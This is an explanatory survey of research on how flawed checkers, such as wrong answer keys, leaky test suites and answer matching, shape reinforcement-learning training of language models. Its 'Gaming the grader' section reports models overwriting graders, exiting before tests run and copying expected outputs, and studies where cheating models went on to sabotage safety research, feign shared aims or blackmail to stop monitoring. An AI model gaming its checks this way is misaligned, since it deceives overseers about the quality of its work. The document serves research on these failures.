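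After removing the correct keys, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the wrong ones that remained. Accuracy was 9.0% lower than with clean keys on MATH-500, and 8.5% and 10.0% lower on two sets of contest problems. That was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. They then mixed wrong and right keys in different proportions. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. Five modified algorithms, including one given the true error rates, did little better than ordinary GRPO.

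Zhu and Kang object that randomly reversing verdicts is a poor model of practical checkers, which usually apply a fixed rule and so return the same verdict every time. The wrong answer keys they use in training are also answers the model already tends to give, and average reward during training was 149% higher with these keys than with correct ones. They call this a confirmation bias loop.

The formula can explain the harm if it is applied to each problem separately. When the answer key is one of the model's own wrong answers, the checker rejects every correct solution, so the TPR is 0 and J is negative. The model should get worse at those problems while it improves on the others, which an average J over the whole dataset doesn't show.

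*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used nearly the same kind of error and reports a milder effect. It replaced a share of the answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most of seven combinations of model and subject, performance stayed close to the level reached with correct keys when up to 30% of the keys were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science with 70% wrong, while Llama models in the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, deteriorated once 50% were wrong. At low error rates the two papers may differ more in wording than in results, since a 1.5% loss could also count as "close".

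The effect of a wrong key also depends on whether the model can produce the matching answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates active wrong keys, which the model can produce, from inactive ones, which it cannot and so learns nothing from. Keys that the model matches only rarely, by chance, may do the most harm. When Zhu and Kang used random integers as keys, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. They do not explain why, but a lone match in one of their groups of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9, which strongly pushes the model towards a meaningless answer.

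Zhu and Kang's last experiment used human errors in Text2SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. They checked 600 training examples by hand and found errors in 372 (62%). Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Few datasets have this many errors, but these came from people rather than the model, so an answer key can do real damage without sharing the model's biases.

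### When the same wrong program always passes

The formula assigns every wrong solution the same chance of being accepted, but a test suite's errors are systematic. Suppose that on one problem the model writes the right program with probability 0.1, a wrong program that the tests always accept with probability 0.3, and programs that the tests always reject with probability 0.6. The TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so J is about 0.67. By the formula, the model should learn to solve the problem.

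What follows is a deduction from the model, not an experimental result. Take rejection fine-tuning first, and again assume that the trained model reproduces its kept data exactly. The table compares random errors at these rates with the repeating error:

| Rounds of training | Right programs, random errors | Right programs, repeating error | Programs that pass, repeating error |
|---|---|---|---|
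| 0 | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 25% | 100% |

The two kinds of error look identical after one round. In later rounds, a checker with random errors keeps filtering out wrong programs, because each must pass by chance again. With the repeating error, the wrong programs that remain pass every time, so the checker removes no more of them. The FPR on this problem has risen from one third to 1 and J has fallen from 0.67 to 0, although the checker is unchanged. Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change over time, so this case does not contradict their formula, but a J measured before training does not predict where training will end.

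GRPO makes the wrong program more common relative to the right one. Both accepted programs get the same advantage, about +1.22 at the start, and the rejected ones get −0.82. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the push on each program's log-odds is its advantage times its current probability, so the wrong program, which is three times as likely as the right one, gets three times the push. They use these equations to show that when several correct solutions compete, the one most common at the start crowds out the others. The checker accepts both programs equally, so by the same argument the wrong one crowds out the right one. In practice, learning would nearly stop once almost every attempt passed, which might leave the right program some share.

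The starting proportions decide the outcome. If the right program had started at 0.3 and the accepted wrong one at 0.1, J would have been 0.86 and the right program would have won. The two cases differ far less in their error rates than in their results.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested repeating checker errors in actual training. They used decimal arithmetic because it can be checked exactly, which let them add their own errors and still measure true success. Each question had three to six numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and every step used fresh questions. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drawing four attempts per question.

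Each faulty checker combined the exact one with a single rule. Some rules rejected right answers or accepted wrong ones at random. Others accepted any wrong answer close enough to the true one, or any output that contained a chosen word. The table shows the share of 500 test questions that each model answered correctly on one attempt:

| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
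| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers written with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
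| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes besides normal learning. In a *delay*, true success lags behind the clean run but ends up close to it. In a *plateau*, it rises but levels off below the clean run. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, though the OLMo run that lost half its right answers was still 13.5 points behind when training ended. Systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses.

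Systematic false negatives do little harm because the model can avoid them. If the checker rejects right answers written in one format, the model learns to use another. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. The exception is a checker that rejects every possible right answer to some kind of question, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

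The plateaus match the example with the two accepted programs. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the advantages fell to nearly zero and learning stalled while many answers were still slightly off.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" differ

The checker automatically passes answers that use either word, but the models lose 20 to 40 percentage points of accuracy with "Certainly" and nearly all of their accuracy with "python". With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. One such answer to the sum above gave −33.054, when the true value is 79.637.

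Egashira and colleagues capture the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of the exact-checker advantage over all outputs that contain the trigger t

An attempt's exact-checker advantage is the advantage it would have received if the checker had made no errors. In a group of four attempts with two right answers, a trigger that appears only in the two right answers has a C of +1, and one that appears in one right and one wrong answer has a C of 0. C therefore measures whether the behaviour that goes with a trigger tends to help or hurt.

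They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time making a different three-word phrase the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Outputs containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

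Phrases with a positive C led to a plateau. They tend to appear with correct sums, so the model picked them up while learning the task and then received full reward whatever it answered. Phrases with a negative C led to collapse if they were common at the start. For example, "reason step by" is part of the instructions, and the model ended up repeating those instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative C usually died out. "Let me verify" has nearly the same C as "reason step by", but it was rarer at the start, and the model ended up almost normal.

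The harm depends on the model as well as the checker. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so that trigger had no effect on it. Accepting approximate answers had only held back the base models, but it made this model worse under most tolerances, probably because the model could already produce close but wrong answers easily.

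Some systematic errors were hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any output whose length fell in a certain range, the FPR mostly stayed below 0.3 and training only slowed, presumably because hitting a length is harder than writing a particular word. Making the trigger less reliable also reduced exploitation. When "python" triggered a pass only 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger.

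### A smaller error that did more harm

Shrinking the set of wrong answers that a checker accepts can make training worse, so the error rate is not all that matters. Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepts answers close to the true value and limited its tolerance to one side. If the true value is 100, for example, a checker that had accepted anything from 90 to 110 would now accept only 100 to 110. The one-sided checker accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, so its false positive rate at the start of training is lower, yet both models did worse with it, OLMo especially.

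The two-sided checker accepts answers from a model that aims at the true value and misses slightly in either direction. The one-sided checker rejects about half of these near misses, so aiming too high is safer. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error systematically teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but they did not test it separately.

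The main results held across three random seeds, two other variants of GRPO and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The biggest limitation is that Egashira and colleagues designed the checker errors themselves. A real test suite does not accept every program that contains a certain word, and its weak spots may be much harder for a model to find.

Evidence from checkers with naturally occurring errors is less controlled, but shows the same outcomes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model acted as the checker and tended to approve stock openings. After training, 94.26% of the outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". With another such judge, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Plesner and colleagues trained a model with a 4-billion-parameter judge that predicted test results instead of running the tests. The judge's scores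 kept rising while the model's real score fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the real score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from training on real tests. Each judge was used in only one run. Both accepted over 90% of correct programs, so the weaker judge's problem was probably that it accepted wrong ones.

### Occasional exact checks

Developers sometimes have an accurate checker that is too slow or expensive to use on every attempt. Egashira and colleagues tried using it at regular intervals and a faulty checker the rest of the time.

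For the errors that cause a plateau, using the exact checker on one step in 10 (50 of 500 steps) was mostly enough, and true success then followed the clean curve with a delay. For "python", one exact step in 10 only slowed the collapse slightly, but one in two prevented it.

The exact steps did not usually remove the exploit. In most runs the FPR still rose to 1, because the models learned to include the trigger in answers that were also correct. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so every advantage on its steps was zero and the models learned only from the exact steps. The remedy therefore fails when the trigger comes with behaviour that prevents correct answers. When the trigger is "python", the steps between exact checks keep pushing the model towards invented output, and one exact step in 10 is too few to reverse this.

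This also limits how much the remedy can save. If the faulty checker contributes nothing late in training, developers run many steps that teach the model nothing. They also need an exact checker, which is trivial for arithmetic but which nobody has for a bug fix in a large project.

### Where repeated filtering ends up

All of these experiments stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about the long run for a much simpler learner, one that fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and an output. The learner starts from an estimate based on a little real data and gets no more real data after that. In each round it generates data from its current estimate, a checker discards some of the data, and the learner fits a new estimate to what remains.

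The checker has its own belief about the right coefficients, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center, and accepts any data point that lies close enough to what that belief predicts. It answers only yes or no. They prove that for a suitable process of this kind,

expected squared distance from the checker's belief after k rounds ≤ ρ^(2k) × (the same distance at the start) + a noise term

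where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted data points per round grows without limit. The estimate then converges to the checker's belief, whether or not that belief is true. A stricter checker gets the learner there faster, but the destination is the same.

A checker with a small bias can therefore help at first and hurt later. Suppose the true slope is 2.0, the checker uses a slope of 2.3, the learner's first estimate is 1.5, and each round halves the gap between the learner's estimate and 2.3. The estimates run 1.5, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.25. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, stays there for a round, and then climbs towards 0.3. Anyone who stopped after the second round would conclude that the loop works. If the checker's bias were larger than the learner's initial error, the loop would leave the learner worse off than no training.

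The proof rests on strong assumptions. The relationship must be linear, Yi and colleagues choose the inputs in a special pattern that keeps the coefficients separate, and the checker's tolerance is centred on its belief. The proof depends heavily on the last assumption, because a symmetrical tolerance pulls the estimate towards the checker's belief in each round. A test suite has no such centre. In the example with two accepted programs, rejection fine-tuning doesn't change their proportions, so the loop stops at a mixture that depends on where the model started. The proof's broader point still applies to test suites: filtering can remove what the checker rejects but can't add information the checker lacks.

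In experiments outside the theorem, Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images, keeping the 10% for each digit that a checker rated most realistic. With a checker trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off at a score of 21.17 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker checkers, quality levelled off earlier or declined. They also tested a 135-million-parameter language model that summarised news articles over 15 rounds. It too improved and levelled off, but its checker compared each summary with a human-written reference. The experiment therefore shows the gains from a good checker, but does not test what a biased one does to a language model over many rounds.

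## What did a leaky test suite do to models trained on it?

The researchers in the arithmetic experiments built the checker's errors themselves, but Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) studied errors already present in a widely used test suite. Zhang trained pairs of small models that differed only in which tests decided the reward. The models trained on the weaker tests performed almost as well as the others. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses, number of runs and success criteria before the data existed.

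### Same model, same tasks, different tests

Both runs in a pair used GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with groups of eight attempts and the same random seeds. The leaky run rewarded a program for passing its task's original tests, of which there were about three. The stricter run instead rewarded it for passing MBPP+'s extra tests, about 105 per task. Zhang ran five pairs with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, then repeated the design with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The extra tests were also used to score the trained models on 292 tasks outside the training set, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+.

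The leaky run's lead in training reward came entirely from programs that passed the weak tests but failed the extra, stronger ones. Its programs earned the reward about 58.8% of the time, compared with 50.4% in the stricter run, a lead of 8.37 percentage points. Only 50.0% of its programs also passed the extra tests.

On the unseen tasks, the stricter run scored 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, and the upper bound stayed below that for all three models.

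The 1.5-point margin is wide, given that neither run improved the models much. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. If the true gap were 0.75 points, the leaky tests would have reduced the model's improvement by more than a third. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss, but not a smaller one that would matter if it kept growing over a longer run.

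### Which tasks leaked

Zhang could predict which tasks would produce more false positives. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and ran the original and extra tests on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. Across tasks, the rank correlation between leakiness and the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed it. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.70 for Llama.

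Eighteen of the 250 training tasks produced about half of all the false positives. On the 77 tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

The audit takes little computing time but requires the stronger tests, and a developer who has those can train on them directly. It also misses some leaks, because 16 programs are a small sample. The programs from training revealed false positives on 74 tasks that the audit had scored as clean.

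One result suggests that the leaky tests did more harm on some tasks than the small average gap shows. On the 47 unseen MBPP tasks with leaky tests, the stricter Qwen run led by 1.60 points, while on the other 81 it trailed by 0.03. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and five tasks account for 60% of the gap. With DeepSeek-Coder, the leaky run led by 1.39 points on such tasks.

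### How many of the false positives were really wrong?

In the Qwen runs on the leaky tests, 2,821 programs earned reward but failed the extra tests. Zhang classified all of them using written rules and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests.

Some of the reference solutions behind MBPP+'s expected outputs are faulty. For a task that asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters, the reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests expect wrong answers, such as 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa". For a task about removing names that start with a lowercase letter, the reference adds a condition that isn't in the description, so correct code fails 38 of 111 tests. Other extra tests pass decimal numbers to functions that should accept only whole numbers, or check whether an empty expression is balanced, which the description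 doesn't specify. Others stop correct programs for being slow.

The 95% interval for the share of truly wrong programs is wide, 36% to 61%, because the false positives cluster in a few tasks. The estimate also fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang found more faults in the tests, and further checking could lower it again. The same audit gave 45.37% for DeepSeek-Coder and 62.78% for Llama, whose false positives Zhang examined less thoroughly.

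About 15% of the programs rewarded in the leaky Qwen runs failed the extra tests, but only about 7% were actually wrong. The 7% figure is close to Rajan's estimate of 6.4 to 10.5% for the SWE-smith training data. The experiment therefore compared a leaky test suite with a stricter one that rejected some correct programs, which may have reduced the stricter run's advantage.

A stronger model can spot many of these errors by reading the code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a correct program from the small models above a false positive about 89% of the time, but only 62% of the time when it had written the programs itself. Another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored only 59% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs, so the drop does not show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro favors its own work. The errors that stronger models make on these tasks seem to be harder for any reader to spot.

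### Selecting old errors or teaching new ones

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones. If the models had learned to exploit the weak tests, false positives should have made up a growing share of the rewarded programs. In the Qwen runs, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It stayed flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder.

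The wrong programs did not converge on a single trick either. On the task that leaked most persistently, all 55 truly wrong programs differed from one another, and a search through all three models' false positives found no signs of deliberate cheating.

The most direct evidence comes from the models before training. Zhang took 11 tasks with persistent false positives and sampled new programs from the three untrained models. Among all these programs, the typical wrong output was less common than among the trained models' false positives on all 11 tasks. Among only the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, it was at least as common on 9 of the 11 tasks, or on 7 or 10 with other ways of averaging across the models. On most of these tasks, selecting programs with the weak tests was therefore enough to produce the higher rate without any training.

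GRPO could reinforce these errors. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program was a false positive, so all the positive reinforcement went to programs that failed the extra tests. When a group contained both false positives and rewarded programs that passed the extra tests, GRPO gave them the same advantage.

Zhang trained DeepSeek-Coder and Llama for 800 steps, with three seeds each, to check whether 400 steps were too few. False positives still did not grow as a share of rewarded programs. The test was sensitive enough to make this an informative negative result for DeepSeek-Coder, but for Llama it would have missed a rise of about four percentage points more than half the time.

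The models passed more tests as training went on, so if false positives stayed the same share of passing programs, training increased their number. The same happens under rejection fine-tuning in the earlier example, where one right and one wrong program both always pass.

### Why the controlled experiments collapsed and this one did not

The phrases that caused the collapses in Egashira and colleagues' experiments were also common in the models' outputs from the start, but the same behaviour earned a reward more often there than in MBPP. In the arithmetic experiments, one phrase made the checker accept any answer to any question, so every training step could reinforce it. In MBPP, each task's tests have a different gap, so a program that exploits the gap in one task's tests doesn't work on the next task.

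Zhang's runs were also too short to reinforce any one program much. The published counts work out to 6,400 attempts per run, or about three groups of eight for each task, so a wrong program that always passed would have had about three chances to be reinforced, or about six in the 800-step runs. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained on the same problems dozens of times.

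Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction across the studies they survey. Errors tied to particular inputs, which the model cannot trigger at will, have bounded effects or gradually lower accuracy. They also describe a model that found an error nobody had planted. In a logic benchmark, the model should infer a general rule, but the checker looks only at the labels the rule assigns. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained with reinforcement learning listed the labels without finding a rule. That shortcut works on every problem in the benchmark, unlike the gaps in MBPP's tests.

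Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short Python functions and at most 800 steps. Larger models might find gaps in the tests that these could not. Longer programs leave more room for errors that tests miss, and Zhang cites a study of long coding tasks in which the problem grew with program size.

### Filtering fine-tuning data with model-written tests

Developers also use weak tests to filter many fine-tuning datasets. In a common recipe, a strong model writes coding problems, solutions and tests, and the developers train another model on the solutions that pass. Several studies have found that this filtering adds little benefit.

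*OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds training data for reasoning models, used GPT-4o-mini to write a test for each answer containing Python code in a pool of 45,000 question-and-answer pairs. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 examples filtered with these tests, and separately on 16,000 drawn at random. The model trained on the random sample scored slightly higher on all three coding benchmarks, for example 38.5% against 36.0% on LiveCodeBench.

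*OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) reports a similar comparison with 500,000 examples per set. Data that passed model-written tests was clearly better than data that failed all of them, but only marginally better than a random sample. The paper attributes this to the filter choosing among problem-solution pairs instead of picking the best solution to each problem, so it also changed which problems the model trained on.

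In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere on 70,000 solutions by DeepSeek-V3 and 70,000 public ones. Requiring each solution to pass two model-written tests instead of one raised the average benchmark score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The dataset stayed the same size, but the stricter filters removed more of the hard problems. In a separate comparison, training data weighted towards hard problems beat data weighted towards easy ones by 6 points, even though solutions only had to pass 60% of their tests. A stricter filter can therefore hurt more by removing hard problems than it helps by removing wrong solutions.

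To isolate the effect of correctness, Gureja and colleagues trained models on two sets of solutions to the same 41,000 problems. Solutions in one set passed 85% of their tests on average, and those in the other passed 5%. The better set gave a score only 3 points higher, although the public solutions in the training mix may have hidden part of the effect. Zhou and colleagues also held the problems fixed, and found that gains fell roughly in proportion to the drop in the share of correct programs.

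Human coders reviewed 300 Python examples and found that only 21% of the model-written tests were both correct and complete, while another 53.6% were correct but missed cases. Tests written by junior programmers accepted 49% of the solutions that the model-written tests had rejected.

False rejections on that scale help explain why a looser rule sometimes worked better. Accepting solutions that passed 60 to 80% of their tests usually gave better models than requiring all of them, but this depended on the tests. When the model wrote tests from the problem description alone, lowering the threshold to 70% lowered the score on a hard benchmark by half a point. When the model also saw a solution and some earlier tests and aimed for edge cases, the lower threshold raised the score by a point. Sol-Ver's much looser rule, which accepted any program that passed at least one test, made its model worse.

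In all these studies, a stronger model than the one being trained wrote the solutions, and the training happened once. They provide little evidence about errors that build up when a model trains repeatedly on its own work.

### Kimi-Dev's test writer

A weak check can also reward weak tests. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real projects and to write tests that reproduce those bugs. The model earned a reward for a fix that passed the project's own tests, and for a test that failed on the original code but passed with the human developer's fix in place.

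Under that rule, a test has to reject only one wrong program, the original buggy code. Yang and colleagues found that the model sometimes earned the reward with tests that covered too little. One task was to add a filter to Django, a web framework, that makes each item in a list safe to display. The model's test checked only one of the two places that needed checking and did not cover text already marked as safe. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a test left out a rule about powers that the human tests included. Yang and colleagues describe such cases as occasional, without giving a rate, and acknowledge that the test writer's rising reward overstated its improvement.

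The tests were still useful. After training, the model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each SWE-bench Verified task and submitted the patch that did best on the tests. This raised its success rate from 48.0%, with one patch and one test, to 60.4%. But with 30 patches per task, it wrote at least one correct patch for 73.8% of the tasks, so it often had a correct patch and did not submit it.

More recent work suggests that training can strengthen the tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on the verifying role raised the share of incorrect repairs the model rejected from 73.0% to 87.4%, and that the model also accepted more of the correct ones. Before this training, the median test contained no assertions, so it could not fail a program for giving the wrong answer. Afterwards, it contained 11. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone gave about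 a third of the improvement.

### Gaming the grader

The false positives in Zhang's experiment look like real attempts to solve the task that miss a case. A model can also get wrong work accepted by exploiting the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can end the program before any test runs, overwrite the test files, or copy the expected outputs into a table. The boundary between the two is not always sharp, but the distinction matters for training because a trick that defeats the grader usually works on many tasks.

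Models can quickly come to rely on such tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which uses small open models, finds that if a few examples of cheating get into the fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning can amplify them into widespread cheating, which then carries over to kinds of task not seen in training. A fine-tuning filter that lets through a few such examples may therefore do more damage than its error rate suggests.

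In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning can lead models to misbehave in other ways. The models they studied also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and made the test cases wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at two ways to cheat. Runs that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt by the end of 24 training steps. The researchers then tested the models in unrelated situations where a model could, for example, blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague. Misbehaviour rose in the runs that had learned to cheat, but not in the others.

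This setup was designed to produce cheating, using tests that a model could pass only by cheating, along with hints. It shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary leaky tests lead models to cheat.

When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable for this task, the models still cheated, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The Anthropic team had found the same, though another 2026 replication found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

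Jose and Stastny also trained the model, before it learned to cheat, on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then described cheating approvingly, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

If permission to cheat can block the wider misbehaviour, the harm probably depends on the model treating its behaviour as a violation, not just on being rewarded for wrong code. An honest mistake, such as overlooking an edge case, involves no violation. Zhang makes the same distinction but did not test whether rewarding honest mistakes affects behaviour more widely.

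## What does a model learn when only its final answer is checked?

Even the weak tests in Zhang's experiment ran the programs, whereas answer matching ignores the reasoning in a math solution. A self-training loop that uses answer matching therefore trains on any reasoning that reaches the right answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. The loop reinforces the whole text of an accepted solution, including the reasoning, which the model is supposed to reuse on new problems.

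### How a wrong argument reaches a right answer

The most detailed catalogue of such solutions comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. Four annotators then read its solutions to competition problems and sorted the flaws behind its right answers into six types:

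| Type of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0, but x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s, which gives 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle step | After some confused lines, writes x = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
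| Unproven assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, as the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Error that does not matter | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

One solution contains three of these. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to the positive integers, such that for every n

F + G = f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1

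where F is the result of applying f to n repeatedly, g(n) + 1 times in all, and G is the result of applying g to n repeatedly, f(n) times in all. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

The model first guesses f(n) = n and g(n) = n, which fails at n = 1 because the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. A second guess also fails. In the miracle step, the model substitutes f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, although nothing earlier suggests them. It then checks the pair at n = 1, gets 2 = 2, and declares it a solution for all n.

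The hard part is showing that no other pair works. The model takes f(f(n)) to be n², when it is n, and gets n² + 1 = n + 1. It notes that this is not true for every n and concludes that its pair is the only solution. Taken literally, the failed equation would rule out the pair the model had just accepted. But the final answer matches the reference, so the whole text gets full reward.

Mang and colleagues suspect that miracle steps come from memory. They made the model answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was on the list for 33 to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The list contained the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% of those with other flaws. A model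 that has seen a problem and its answer in pretraining could start a derivation, get lost, and jump to the answer it remembers. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and that easy problems or good guesses could explain part of it.

### Why yes/no questions are worst

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, write the expected reward under answer matching as

expected reward ≈ α + ε(1 − α)

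where α is the share of attempts with valid reasoning and ε is the chance that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. The share of rewarded attempts with invalid reasoning is then ε(1 − α) divided by the whole sum. This is the Bayes calculation from the first section, with ε as the false positive rate.

Suppose 30% of the model's attempts contain valid reasoning and the others end in a random guess. On a yes/no question, 54% of the rewarded attempts would have unsound reasoning. That share falls to 32% with five options, as in the questions STaR trained on, and to 0.2% with a thousand possible answers.

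In this formula, the reward rises when better reasoning raises α or when better guessing or recall raises ε. When the model cannot reason through a question at all, α is zero and all the reward comes from ε. If the question is yes/no, about half the attempts pass, and training makes the correct answer to that question more probable without teaching the model how to reach it.

A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly after faulty reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) shows a physics question about pairs of magnets in which the model picks the right option, B, after saying that two facing south poles attract. The same can happen on open-ended questions with few plausible answers. Ye and colleagues quote a puzzle that asks for the fewest weighings needed to find a counterfeit among four coins that weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against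 the 3- and 5-gram coins, which would not balance even if all four were genuine. It still gives the right answer, 2.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models solving math problems with models judging which of two responses was better. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the models' solutions against reference solutions and hardly ever found right answers with wrong reasoning. When judging responses, models often chose correctly but gave a flawed explanation for their choice.

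### How common it is

Other studies of open-ended math problems found far more flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues had Claude check the correct answers among 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of them. They note that this kind of audit only approximates careful human judgement, particularly when the reasoning makes subtle unsupported jumps.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had human annotators read solutions by Llama and Qwen models step by step. The annotators marked a solution with a right answer as flawed if it skipped essential steps, contained a logical or calculation error, or misinterpreted a concept or the problem. They could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer. Mang and colleagues counted such slips as a type of flaw, so the two studies measure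 slightly different things.

Solutions that reached the right answer were more often flawed on harder benchmarks. The type of model mattered more than its size. On AIME problems, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B had a larger share of flawed solutions among its right answers than a Qwen math model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

Wang and colleagues drew up to 256 solutions per problem and used a reward model to pick among them. Accuracy rose, but a gap remained between the accuracy measured by answer matching and the accuracy the annotators found. The gap was larger for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer, so every extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Mang and colleagues' model reached the right answer within 1,024 attempts on 57.9% of the 2024 AIME problems. The figure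 fell to 26.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro also checked the reasoning.

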